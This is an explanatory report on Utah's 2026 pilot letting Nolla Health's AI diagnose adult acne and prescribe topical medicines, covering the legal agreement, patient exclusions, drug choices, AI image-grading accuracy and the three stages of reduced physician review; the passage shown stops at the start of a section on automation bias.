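# Safeguards and staged physician oversight in Utah's Nolla Health acne prescribing pilot

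## How Utah authorized an AI system to prescribe for acne

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system to start diagnosing acne and writing initial prescriptions for it. The system belongs to Nolla Health (Nolla), the trading name of Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary Magic Health Services, LLC. Patients use it through the company's app, Nolla Derm. The permission lasts twelve months and covers adults in Utah with mild-to-moderate acne. The AI may prescribe only topical medicines (creams, gels and lotions). At the start of the pilot, physicians approve every prescription before it is issued. As the pilot continues, they review fewer prescriptions, and only after they are issued. According to ABC News's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), Nolla describes the pilot as the first in the United States in which a state regulator has authorized AI to issue initial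 prescriptions.

Utah already had AI systems handling prescriptions, but only renewals. In a refill pilot, such as the one that the company Doctronic began in October 2025, the AI may renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, but a physician must prescribe any new drug or change in dose or frequency. A clinician has therefore already assessed the patient, diagnosed the disease and chosen the drug, and the software only has to check whether anything has changed since. Nobody has done that work for a new acne patient, so the AI has to determine whether the spots in the photographs are acne, how severe they are, whether anything about the patient rules a drug out, and which drug to recommend. An error at this stage can mean treating the wrong disease from the outset, rather than wrongly prolonging a treatment that a clinician once chose.

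The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), which supervises these pilots, acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that starting new treatments "carries higher clinical responsibility". It puts Nolla in a separate class of "care pathway" pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a few conditions by fixed protocol. The only other member of the class is Expect Fitness, whose software designs pelvic floor exercises for women.

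Nolla's pilot covers a short list of skin treatments, while Utah's refill pilots each cover between 20 and 200 medicines for chronic conditions and mental health. The Office says it becomes less willing to test a use of AI as the harm from a wrong answer gets worse and harder to undo. By that rule, acne is a fairly natural place to try new prescriptions, because the task is harder than a refill but a mistake will usually do less harm.

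### A contract that relaxes a rule

The Legislature created the Office in May 2024, inside the Utah Department of Commerce. The Office studies how people in Utah use AI, recommends changes to the law, and runs what it calls a regulatory sandbox, where a company can test a product under looser rules and closer supervision than usual. The governing statute is chapter 13-72 of the Utah Code, where the sandbox is named the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program. Its main tool is the regulatory mitigation agreement ("mitigation agreement"), a contract that relaxes specific state rules for one company and one product for a set period.

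The Office cannot grant one alone, because the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For Nolla, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing (the Division), which enforces the state's licensing laws for occupations and professions. The parties to Nolla's contract, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, are the Office, the Division and the two Magic Health companies, so the Division could have blocked it by refusing to sign.

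The Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists several forms of relief: exemptions from a rule, caps on penalties, safe harbors for companies that follow their negotiated terms, and cure periods (30 days, for example) in which a company can fix a breach before owing any penalty. Any law or rule that the contract does not expressly relax stays in force, including any that change during the pilot. A mitigation agreement does not change the rule for anyone else, because only the Legislature or the responsible agency can do that.

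A state can temporarily waive its own requirements, but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, made this point about Nolla to ASCO AI in Oncology, in *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A state waiver leaves open whether Nolla's software is a medical device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and, if it is, whether the company needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot started. The Office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction, which may well be right but does not answer either question.

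The main body of Nolla's contract does not specify which state rule Utah relaxed, leaving that to an annex, Schedule A. Ordinarily a person needs a state license to practice medicine, as KSL noted in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The Office is clear that a mitigation agreement does not license an AI company to practice a regulated profession. Most likely, the Division has agreed not to enforce the licensing laws against Nolla for letting software do part of a physician's work.

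Two details support that reading. The contract preserves the right of injured users, third parties and the state's subdivisions "other than the Division" to seek remedies from Nolla, an exception that makes sense if the Division is the body agreeing not to enforce. The Utah Department of Commerce also describes the relief in another refill pilot, run by Legion Health, as a waiver of specific enforcement actions by the Division over the use of AI to authorize renewals. Nolla's relief presumably extends the same approach to diagnosis and first prescriptions.

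The contract falls under a version of chapter 13-72 that is only a few months older than the pilot. H.B. 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), rewrote much of the chapter, effective 6 May 2026. The old text defined mitigation largely as leniency after something had gone wrong. It covered when a company might owe users restitution, how long it had to cure a breach, and how far civil fines would be reduced. The new text describes a contract that lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with that use, which describes Nolla's agreement much better. The bill also added a second instrument, the joint interpretation agreement, for companies that need to know how an existing law applies to their product but don't need relief from it.

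Several of the changes increased state control. Agency heads now sign, where the old text referred only to "relevant agencies". Every contract must set out what the company has to disclose to consumers and what it has to report so that the Office can audit it. However, the Legislature loosened the law on the limits to a pilot's scope. These used to include the number and types of users and the geography, but now they "may include" them. The Office's public explainer, *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, still lists the number of users among the details every agreement must specify. The change makes little practical difference for Nolla, since its first two stages do cap patient numbers.

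H.B. 320 also allowed longer pilots. The first term still may not exceed twelve months, but a company can now request two twelve-month extensions instead of one. It must ask at least 30 days before the current term ends, and the Office must answer before that term ends. The Office can end a contract at any time and for any reason.

### The review before signing

To qualify, a company must satisfy the Office on five points: technical competence, enough money to meet its obligations, a plan to monitor and reduce the risks, a test whose size and length fit those risks, and benefits to consumers. The Office's explainer describes the last requirement as likely benefits that outweigh the risks, but the statute requires only potentially substantial benefits that "may outweigh" them.

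A company first submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages describing the company, the product and the relief it wants. If the Office is interested, it meets the applicant and brings in the relevant state agencies. The company then writes an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages or more, covering clinical scope, the technology, the rollout and risk management. The Office scores this proposal against a rubric, but a company does not need to answer yes to every question. The Office will generally accept "concrete commitments" to build a safeguard later, or an explanation of why that safeguard would not work for the product. Some safeguards described in a proposal may therefore not exist yet at the time of signing.

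The extended proposal then goes to outside reviewers. Some are clinicians with experience in the field, and some belong to the Office's advisory network. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, lists some of the network's members: physicians; a pharmacist; Michelle Mello, who teaches health policy and law at Stanford; and Jennifer Dailey-Provost, the minority whip in Utah's House of Representatives. In the same slides, the Office asked the board to help it evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals.

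In 2026 the board set up an AI working group, which meets regularly with the Office, hears proposals, and comments on clinical risks and treatment protocols. The Office acknowledges that the board has raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised. The board's role is advisory, and it is not a signatory. The company revises its proposal, usually more than once, after comments from the board and other reviewers. These revisions cover matters such as which patients qualify, which drugs the AI may choose, and when it must hand a case to a human.

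The company next gives the Office a live demonstration or, preferably, a test version that staff can use at their own pace, so that they can red-team the product, or deliberately try to make it fail. If the product contains generative AI, the company also submits the cases from its own red-teaming. It submits its customer terms, privacy policy and insurance policy at the same stage. The two sides settle the text of the contract only after all these steps.

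Unusually, Schedule B of the contract is the company's own extended proposal, with trade secrets removed. Nolla therefore wrote the first draft of its own safety rules, which affects every safeguard in the pilot. It must follow the proposal's methods and safety protocol, may not use the relief for any service outside the proposal, and can change the proposal only if all parties sign. In response to concern about this arrangement, the Office says that applicants may propose benchmarks, but that the Office and the regulating agency must approve them, with advice from the clinical reviewers.

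ASCO AI in Oncology reported that practicing physicians, dermatologists and members of the Utah government reviewed Nolla's design before approval. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told KSL that members of the medical licensing board also took part. The Office now promises that evaluators from outside the state government will review new proposals clinically and technically, but it introduces this promise with the words "moving forward", which suggests that the extra review came too late to apply to Nolla.

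### Nolla and its patients

Nolla began in Norway. *Nolla Health Gets $4.5M To Bring AI-Powered Dermatology Care Model to US* (Ostertag, 2025) reports that it treated more than 50,000 patients there in six months before opening in the United States in September 2025, with $4.5 million from investors led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. Its American acne app, available in more than 40 states, cost $59 a month and provided daily AI skin scans, a treatment plan reviewed by a clinician, and topical medicines by mail. AI therefore already did much of the assessment before Nolla came to Utah. The pilot changes when, and eventually whether, a clinician checks the plan. Utah patients pay from $4.99 a month, which Nolla describes as a discount.

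A new patient first verifies their identity, gives informed consent and fills in a questionnaire about their health, including family history. Their face is then scanned from five angles and photographed in different lighting. The AI analyzes the images, maps the skin and produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The company says the AI can only select from preapproved treatment pathways. Nolla says patients get a plan in 10 to 15 minutes, but for the first 100 patients, physicians must approve the prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.

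Patients then have weekly check-ins. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor and one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, told KSL that patients who do well carry on, while those who do not get the results they want "get bumped up to one of our clinicians". Patients can also message a licensed physician through the app at any time, at no extra cost.

### When the twelve months began

The contract's term starts on the date Nolla makes the AI available to customers and delivers written notice of this to the Office, not on the day of signing. KSL reported that the pilot began on Monday, 5 October 2026. Nolla announced it that day and invited Utah residents to download the app. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported that Boyd presented the state's healthcare AI initiative at a news conference the same day.

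ASCO AI in Oncology is less consistent. Its article of 8 October gives September 2026 as the pilot's launch date and 5 October 2027 as its end date. At least one of these dates must be wrong, because a first term may not exceed twelve months. The parties may have signed in September, but this is a guess. The article also describes two other new pilots, Expect Fitness and a refill service from August AI, as not yet begun, but does not describe Nolla's that way. A start date of 5 October 2026 is therefore much better supported, although none of these outlets mentions the written notice. If the pilot began then, Nolla has until early September 2027 to request an extension, and two extensions would carry the pilot into October 2029.

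### Why Utah and Nolla wanted it

In making the case for the pilot, Boyd told KSL that people "are dissatisfied with the healthcare system, and we have a shortage of workers." He also cited long waits and high prices. He said the sandbox lets the state temporarily try "a business model that is kind of different from the normal regulations" and then judge whether it is beneficial. In a March 2026 interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), he had suggested using AI for tasks at the bottom of a clinician's pile that are routine enough for it to do safely, such as diagnosing pink eye or a urinary tract infection.

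Fadul's reasons are more specific to skin. He told KSL that acne was a good place to start because "you can deal with it quite well ...". He also argued that a dermatologist who sees fewer basic acne cases has more time for melanoma. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on whether the app's patients would otherwise have seen a dermatologist, and some might never have done so. For them the gain would be access to treatment, the benefit Nolla itself stresses. Boyd said the monthly reports cover things like the number of patients and any outcomes observed. Those would not show which patients the app had diverted from dermatologists, but the annual report might. The Office expects one from each company by the end of the eleventh month, covering any measured benefits to public health, including better access and service to underserved populations, and the company's reasons if it wants an extension.

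Fadul and Boyd both see uses for the approach beyond acne. Fadul would like it to spread to radiology and to conditions that a test can confirm, such as influenza and urinary tract infections. Boyd had already listed urinary tract infections in March.

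## Which patients and medicines the pilot allows

The pilot's limit to adults lets in 18-year-olds: the state bars "minors under 18", and Nolla, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), invites residents "18 and older". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the system automatically blocks some patients or escalates them, meaning that it hands them to a human clinician. They are:

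- people under 18
- people with severe or nodulocystic acne (the kind with deep, painful lumps), which the Office ties to a score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment (IGA)
- people who are pregnant or breastfeeding
- people with a known contraindication, such as an allergy or illness that makes a drug unsafe for them
- people with organ impairment, such as kidney or liver disease.

Adults with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

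The AI may prescribe only low-risk topical medicines that doctors would normally try first. The Office gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples, so others may be allowed. The binding list is in Nolla's proposal. The AI may not order oral drugs that act throughout the body, oral hormonal treatments, isotretinoin (often called Accutane) or controlled substances. The last two bans add little because isotretinoin is itself an oral drug and no standard acne drug is a controlled substance.

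These limits apply to the AI, not to Nolla's clinicians. Fadul told KSL that his team handles any medicine that isn't topical. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that Nolla does not currently offer oral medicines, which probably describes what the AI can offer. The AI can also issue refills of the topical medicines.

The age limit probably has more to do with consent than with the drugs. The telehealth company Hers sells acne formulas with some of the same ingredients to patients as young as 13, and Fadul hopes that Nolla will eventually treat patients from that age too. Starting with adults avoids having to involve parents, but it makes the AI's task harder because rosacea and perioral dermatitis, two facial rashes often mistaken for acne, mainly affect adults. Adults are also much more likely than teenagers to be pregnant.

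### What a score of 3.5 means

Clinicians use the IGA to grade the overall severity of a patient's acne at one moment. Versions differ slightly, but the one common in American drug trials has five grades:

| Grade | Name | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | No acne |
| 1 | Almost clear | A few blackheads or whiteheads, and at most one small inflamed spot |
| 2 | Mild | Some blackheads or whiteheads and a few inflamed spots, but no nodules |
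| 3 | Moderate | Up to many blackheads or whiteheads, some inflamed spots, and at most one small nodule |
| 4 | Severe | Up to many spots of both kinds, and possibly a few nodules |

A clinician picks a whole number, so "above 3.5" means grade 4. The half point matters only if scores can be fractions, which averaging could produce. If one physician chooses 3 and another chooses 4, the mean is exactly 3.5, not above it, so the patient stays in the pilot.

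Software could also produce a fractional score. Citing Bloomberg, Sunil writes that the app generates an "acne severity score". Image models commonly estimate a probability for each grade, and a program can use those probabilities to calculate an average grade. Suppose a model gives a patient a 55% chance of moderate acne (grade 3) and a 45% chance of severe acne (grade 4). The score is 3 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.45 = 3.45, which is below the 3.5 cut-off, so the patient passes despite the high chance of severe acne. If the designers thought that missing a severe case was worse than escalating a moderate one, they could lower the cut-off to 3.2. If only those two grades were possible, that would stop anyone with more than a 20% chance of severe acne. Nolla may calculate its score quite differently, and we can't judge 3.5 as a safety margin without knowing how.

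The Office mentions nodulocystic acne and the score together, as if they were one test, but they don't fully overlap. A patient with moderate acne can have one small nodule and would still score 3 and pass, unless Nolla has a separate rule for nodules.

The IGA also leaves out things that affect treatment. It does not measure scarring, and a scan of the face will miss acne on the chest or back, which can be much worse than acne on the face. The Office states no minimum score, although "mild-to-moderate" implies at least grade 2.

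### The three named medicines

Acne begins when oil and dead skin cells plug a pore. Bacteria multiply behind the plug, and the skin around it becomes inflamed. The three drugs act on different parts of this process.

Tretinoin is a retinoid, a compound related to vitamin A. It makes the cells lining the pore shed more normally, so fewer plugs form. SafeMedication's *Acne Treatments Prescribed by Your Doctor* (2025) lists it with adapalene and tazarotene as drugs that reduce both inflammation and the formation of whiteheads. Most side effects occur where the drug is applied and include dryness, redness, peeling, stinging and greater sensitivity to sunlight. They are usually worst in the first few weeks, when some patients stop using it.

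Clindamycin is an antibiotic that stops bacteria from making proteins. On the skin it can cause dryness, burning or peeling. Very little reaches the rest of the body, but in rare cases it can cause severe inflammation of the bowel. The American label therefore warns against its use by anyone with a history of ulcerative colitis, regional enteritis or antibiotic-associated colitis. Patients might not think to mention a bowel disease on an acne questionnaire, so the questionnaire has to ask about it directly.

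Azelaic acid kills bacteria, calms inflammation and helps keep pores open. It also slows pigment production, which makes it useful for the dark marks acne can leave. Patients often notice itching, stinging or tingling. It occasionally lightens the surrounding skin, which is more noticeable on darker skin.

All three count as low risk for similar reasons. The skin absorbs little of the drug, patients need no blood tests, and they can see or feel the common side effects, which fade when treatment stops. The exclusion for organ impairment is therefore quite conservative, and probably serves mostly to keep medically complicated patients out of the pilot.

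Pregnancy is the main reason for caution with tretinoin. Oral retinoids can cause severe birth defects, and doctors extend the warning to topical forms even though much less of the drug enters the blood. Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Pregnancy outcomes following first-trimester exposure to topical retinoids*, pooled studies of 654 exposed pregnancies and 1,375 unexposed ones and found no significant increase in major birth defects. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.65 to 2.29, which rules out a very large effect but not a doubling of the odds.

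The other two drugs do not carry the same warning, and Hers offers pregnant and breastfeeding customers two formulas without tretinoin. Utah could have let the AI do something similar. Excluding these patients is simpler, and it prevents a wrong choice of formula from exposing a known pregnancy to tretinoin.

### How the list compares with guidelines

The American Academy of Dermatology published its most recent full acne guideline in 2024. *Guidelines of care for the management of acne vulgaris* (Reynolds and colleagues) strongly recommends topical retinoids, topical antibiotics and benzoyl peroxide, and gives azelaic acid a weaker, conditional recommendation. All the drugs Utah names are therefore mainstream, but its list notably omits benzoyl peroxide, an antiseptic that kills acne bacteria without making them resistant.

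This matters most for clindamycin. Reynolds and colleagues advise against using a topical antibiotic alone, because bacteria become resistant to it, and recommend combining topical medicines that work in different ways. The 2021 acne guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) also rules out a topical antibiotic alone, but it accepts clindamycin combined with either benzoyl peroxide or tretinoin. The AI could therefore follow the British advice using only the drugs the Office names. Benzoyl peroxide is available without a prescription, so Nolla could tell patients to use it even if the AI never prescribes it. It is unclear from the Office's summary whether the approved treatment pathways prevent the AI from prescribing clindamycin alone. They should, and a fixed rule could easily do this.

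The pilot also needs a rule for how long patients take antibiotics. SafeMedication advises using them only for a short period, again because of resistance. NICE recommends reviewing the first treatment at 12 weeks and continuing any antibiotic beyond six months only in exceptional circumstances. A monthly subscription with AI refills could continue past both the 12-week review and the six-month limit unless the software stops the antibiotic or sends the patient to a clinician.

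Guidance differs on whether creams are enough for moderate acne. SafeMedication tells patients that moderate to severe acne usually needs medicines taken by mouth. AMBOSS's *Acne vulgaris*, a clinical reference, bases the first choice of treatment on severity and the type of spot, but says topical treatments can be used at every stage. NICE allows some topical combinations as a first treatment at any severity. Starting with a cream is therefore defensible for moderate acne, especially if it is close to mild, but some patients whose acne is close to severe will spend weeks on a treatment too weak for them and may scar during that time.

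The weekly check-ins only partly solve this. Topical drugs generally take 6 to 12 weeks to show their full effect, so a check-in after one week can reveal bad irritation but is too early to show reliably whether the treatment has failed.

### Hard stops and the information behind them

A hard stop is a fixed rule that prevents the AI from prescribing when a patient meets an exclusion. The Office says any future proposal for new prescriptions must also have "deterministic, rules-based guardrails". Deterministic means that the same input always gives the same result. This is an advantage over a generative model, whose answer might change with the wording of a question. Engineers can also test such a rule exhaustively, for example by checking that the program refuses every time they enter "pregnant".

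However, the program applies the rule to recorded information that can be wrong. For pregnancy, breastfeeding, allergies and other illnesses, that information comes mostly from the patient, who may not know the answer, misread the question, forget something, or lie to get the medicine. A correct answer can also become outdated. A woman who isn't pregnant in October may be pregnant by January, so the app needs to ask again before a refill.

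The state knows about this weakness. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts in a medical record that a patient may not volunteer, including a recent pregnancy and newly developed chronic kidney disease. Both correspond to exclusions in Nolla's pilot. Access to records would help identify the kidney disease, but it would help less with a pregnancy that no clinician has yet recorded.

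The pilot can rely on questionnaires only because it excludes isotretinoin, a drug too dangerous to prescribe on the patient's word alone. In February 2026 the FDA relaxed some of its rules for isotretinoin and allowed home pregnancy tests during and after treatment. But patients who can become pregnant must still be tested in a medical setting before treatment, as Dermatology Times (2026) reported. Excluding the drug is common among online services. Nurx, which uses human clinicians, does not prescribe it either (*Acne Treatment Online*).

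The age requirement is better protected, because a 16-year-old would need to get past the identity check as well as give a false date of birth. An older sibling's documents might work, but using them takes some effort.

The AI judges severity and the type of spot from the image. Makeup, poor lighting or a phone camera that automatically smooths skin can hide spots. The AI may also misjudge a clear picture, and near the cut-off even a small error can change whether a patient qualifies. It also has to recognize whether the rash is acne at all. Every other rule assumes that it is, but the Office does not list "some other disease" among its examples of exclusions.

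Physician review can catch some of these errors much more easily than others. A physician looking at the photographs can see nodules that the AI missed, but has no way of spotting a false "not pregnant" answer in the questionnaire. This affects one of the conditions for reducing physician review, zero missed hard stops, because only the misses that somebody discovers can be counted.

Beyond the fixed exclusions, the Office says the prescribing pilots must also escalate when a condition seems to be getting worse, when identity or records do not match, or when any safety concern arises. Patients can ask for a human without giving a reason. The Office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. That is a sensible aim, although a company could still save money on clinicians' time by escalating less.

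### How well AI reads photographs of acne

The studies below tested AI on acne photographs. None tested Nolla Derm, and their models are older than the current generation, so Nolla's accuracy may be considerably better. These studies are more useful for showing where errors tend to occur than for estimating Nolla's accuracy.

*Development and accuracy of an artificial intelligence algorithm for acne grading from smartphone photographs* (Seité et al., 2019) used 5,972 images of 1,072 patients. Three dermatologists graded each patient, and the majority grade counted as correct. The algorithm matched that grade 68% of the time, which the researchers judged similar to a dermatologist's performance. It was better at finding inflamed spots than at finding blackheads and whiteheads.

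Later systems scored higher, although on different data and scales. Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Acne Image Grading and Counting via Label Distribution Learning*, trained a model to count spots and grade severity together. It chose the experts' grade about 84% of the time on their set of 1,457 images. Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Acne Object Detection and Acne Severity Grading Using Smartphone Images and Artificial Intelligence*, used the IGA itself. Their system located individual spots in a photograph and used them to predict the grade. The dataset had 1,572 smartphone images, and the system's grades were 85% accurate.

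The failure rate of Utah's hard stop depends on the share of severe cases that the software recognizes as severe, which an overall accuracy figure like 85% does not show. Overall accuracy drops when the software confuses grade 1 with grade 2, but an excluded patient gets through only when it makes an error like grading a 4 as a 3. If 1 in 20 applicants had severe acne and the software recognized 90% of those cases, 25 of 500 applicants would have severe acne, and two or three of them would get a prescription for a cream. These numbers are invented, but Nolla could report the real ones.

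Studies that include only people with acne also pose a problem. A model trained to grade acne will give rosacea a grade too, unless its designers have separately trained it to recognize other diseases.

*A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for the Diagnosis and Classification of Rosacea* (Zhao et al., 2021) describes a model trained on 24,736 photographs. About three quarters showed rosacea, and the rest showed acne, eczema or seborrheic dermatitis (a scaly rash). The model was 93% accurate at separating rosacea from acne, but only 76% accurate at distinguishing among rosacea, seborrheic dermatitis and eczema. Because accuracy depends heavily on which lookalikes the test includes, a good result on rosacea does not show how well a system can identify folliculitis (inflamed hair follicles) or perioral dermatitis (a bumpy rash, usually around the mouth).

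*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu et al., 2020) reports a broader test of an AI that used photographs and medical history to choose among 26 common conditions, including acne and folliculitis. Its first choice matched a panel of dermatologists in 66% of 963 cases. On a subset of those cases, other dermatologists matched the panel 63% of the time and primary care physicians 44%. The AI did at least as well as the specialists on a task that is hard for anyone working from photographs. An acne app has an easier task, since most people who download one probably have acne.

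The consequences of a wrong diagnosis depend on the drug. Doctors prescribe azelaic acid for rosacea as well as acne, so a patient whose rosacea is mistaken for acne may well improve on it. Tretinoin could badly irritate that patient's skin. An antibiotic can aggravate folliculitis caused by yeast, because it removes bacteria that compete with the yeast.

Skin tone is another source of error. Redness is harder to see on darker skin, and collections of medical photographs have tended to include too few images of it. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested how well AI systems separated benign from malignant growths in 656 images. The systems did worse on dark skin, but retraining them on the more diverse images closed the gap, so a developer with the right data can fix the problem. Acne is a different task,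 but the same problem probably arises there too.

Human reviewers do not fully correct for this. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh et al., 2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians on images of 46 skin diseases. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. AI assistance made both groups more accurate overall, but widened the gap between skin tones among the primary care physicians.

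Utah is not an ideal place to measure this because fewer than 2% of its residents are Black. If 500 patients mirrored the population, fewer than ten would be Black. Good overall results could then hide a serious weakness in how the software performs for Black patients, unless Nolla recruits more of them or tests the software on them separately.

### Three invented patients

Anna is 24 and has whiteheads on her forehead and a few inflamed spots on her cheeks. Her identity check confirms her age. She is not pregnant or breastfeeding and reports no allergies or other illnesses. The AI scores her acne severity at 2.1, which is mild. No exclusion applies, so the AI selects a pathway with tretinoin at night and tells her to expect dryness and use sunscreen.

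Ben is 31, and his answers raise no concerns either. His photographs show several deep lumps along his jaw, and the AI scores him at 3.8. That is above the cut-off, so the AI must refer him to a clinician instead of prescribing. He may need oral antibiotics or isotretinoin, neither of which the AI may order. A cream alone would probably have wasted weeks, during which he could have developed scars.

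Clara is 29 and has mild acne, with a score of 2.3. She is five weeks pregnant but doesn't know it, so she answers "no" to the question about pregnancy, and the AI prescribes tretinoin. The AI read her photographs correctly and the rule worked as written, but it should exclude patients like her. Physicians reviewing her case beforehand would very likely have approved the prescription too, because they would have seen the same answer.

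On the available evidence, Clara's baby will most likely be fine, but she should stop using the drug once she learns she is pregnant. How quickly she stops depends on whether the app warned her clearly and asks about pregnancy again. An office visit might not have prevented the mistake, because doctors usually ask about pregnancy before prescribing topical tretinoin but do not routinely test for it. A doctor might have asked a follow-up question about a late period, but a well-designed questionnaire could ask that too.

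### Is acne a low-risk place to begin?

ABC News quotes Nolla as saying it chose acne because the condition is "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence". This is largely true of the drugs. Probably few prescription treatments have a milder downside than azelaic acid. If the AI prescribes it to the wrong person, their face will likely sting, and they can stop using it that day.

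The argument is weaker on diagnosis, which a refill pilot skips. Even critics of the Doctronic pilot conceded in Health Affairs (2026) that refilling stable medicines is "certainly lower risk than diagnosing disease". A "pimple" on an adult's face that will not heal is occasionally a skin cancer. Acne with irregular periods can be a sign of polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that a cream will not treat. The main harm in such cases is delay, because a patient with a prescription reasonably assumes that someone has identified the problem. These cases are rare, and some patients would otherwise have bought a cream at a pharmacy and waited just as long.

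Much of the harm from antibiotic resistance falls on people other than the patient. Unlike a bad reaction to a medicine, it gives the patient nothing to report, so the best protection is a good rule in the treatment pathway.

The case for starting with acne is good, but it does not apply to whatever comes next. Nolla is exploring birth control, according to KSL. Pills that contain estrogen raise the risk of blood clots and stroke, particularly in women who have migraines with aura or who smoke and are over 35. An app would again rely mostly on these women's own answers to exclude them. A wrong answer in the acne pilot will usually lead to a prescription for a fairly harmless cream, whereas a woman who did not mention her migraines could be prescribed a birth control pill and have a stroke.

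## Three stages of decreasing physician review

Nolla's pilot reduces physician review in three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes them in its FAQ, and ABC News reported patient numbers and minimum lengths from Nolla's own announcement. Together they give this plan:

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Physician review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two Utah-licensed physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
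| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | The AI sends prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No stated limit | None stated | The AI sends prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews at least 10% each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology gave a different version, with one physician in Stage 1, daily reviews in Stage 2 and a weekly sample in Stage 3. The Office and Nolla agree with each other on all three points, so their version is much more likely to be right.

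Sources differ on how many patients Stage 2 covers. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives the figure as the next 400 patients, which would bring the total for Stages 1 and 2 to 500. Fadul told KSL that Stage 2 covers approximately the next 500, which would bring the total to about 600.

If Nolla advances as fast as the minimum stage lengths allow, Stages 1 and 2 will together last 12 weeks and Stage 3 will last the remaining 40. The Office calls Stage 3 "long-term operations". Most patients will probably enter the pilot during Stage 3, when a physician is least likely to review their case.

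### The conditions for moving on

Nolla has to meet four conditions before physicians review less:

- The concordance rate (the share of cases in which reviewing physicians agree with the AI) is at least 95%.
- The AI has missed no hard stops.
- No patient has had a serious adverse event.
- The state has approved the move in writing.

This list combines two shorter ones. The Office lists the concordance rate and the hard stops, and says a pilot that meets both can "apply to advance" to Stage 2. Nolla lists the concordance rate, serious adverse events and written approval, and applies them to every move between stages. Nolla introduces its targets with "including", so there may be more.

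Nolla doesn't automatically advance when a stage's minimum length has passed. The Office says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", so Nolla would stay in its current stage with a concordance rate of 94%. It is less clear what happens to new patients in the meantime. If 100 people sign up in the first week, Nolla must either close the app to new patients for three weeks or have physicians approve prescriptions in advance for more than 100 patients. The extra review would be safe, but it would cost Nolla more.

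The condition on serious adverse events is easy to meet. If the treatment seriously harmed 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm in 100 patients (0.97^100). The true rate for acne creams is far below 3%, so even a careless prescriber would very likely meet the condition. It is still useful, because a serious event among so few patients would strongly suggest that something was wrong.

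The hard-stop condition is more demanding, but a clean record is much more informative in a larger trial, where more excluded patients are likely to apply. Suppose five people who should be excluded try to get a prescription during Stage 1. Software that missed 45% of such people would still stop all five about 5% of the time. With 15 such people, software that missed 18% would have about the same chance of stopping them all.

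The size of Stage 1 therefore matters, and the sources disagree on it. The Office says a pilot must show its results "across hundreds of cases" before Stage 2, while Nolla gives 100 patients. Both could be true if one patient can produce several cases, for example through refills or changes of treatment. The Office may also be describing care pathway pilots in general. The binding number is in Schedule B, Nolla's own proposal. For Stage 1, 100 is the better-supported figure because Fadul and several news reports give it, although the news reports probably all got it from Nolla.

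The state could also change the conditions during the pilot. Amending the proposal requires every party's signature, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract requires Nolla to follow the proposal's "oversight methodologies" unless the Office "determines otherwise in writing". On its own, this exception would let the Office relax physician review without the Division's agreement. However, a separate section requires Nolla to follow the proposal's safety protocols and has no such exception, so the Division probably keeps its veto.

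### Stage 1: two physicians before every prescription

Suppose the AI recommends a wrong treatment, and a physician has a 20% chance of missing the mistake. If a second physician independently has the same chance, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so adding the second physician cuts the share of mistakes that reach patients from 20% to 4%.

In practice, the two physicians' lapses will be related. Both look at the same photographs, so bad lighting hides the same nodules from both. They read the same questionnaire, including any false answers. They probably also see the AI's recommendation, because Nolla describes their task as approving "every AI-generated prescription". Working separately keeps the physicians from influencing each other, but the AI can still influence both.

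These invented figures show how much this matters:

| Assumption | One physician misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Their lapses are unrelated | 20% | 4% |
| When one physician misses a mistake, the other misses it 60% of the time | 20% | 12% |
| 15% of mistakes are invisible in the file, and lapses on the rest are unrelated | 20% | 15% |
| Seeing the AI's answer doubles each physician's miss rate, but their lapses are otherwise unrelated | 40% | 16% |

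Clara's unrecognized pregnancy is one of the invisible mistakes, so adding more physicians would not help catch it. The last row shows that two physicians influenced by the AI may do only slightly better than one who never saw its answer.

Even so, Stage 1 should let very few mistakes through. If the AI made five mistakes in 100 prescriptions and the physicians both missed 15% of them, on average fewer than one faulty prescription would reach a patient. The larger worry is that missed mistakes also count as physician agreement with the AI, which makes it look more ready for Stage 2 than it is.

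### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence points against it. Several experiments have measured it by giving clinicians advice the researchers knew was wrong.

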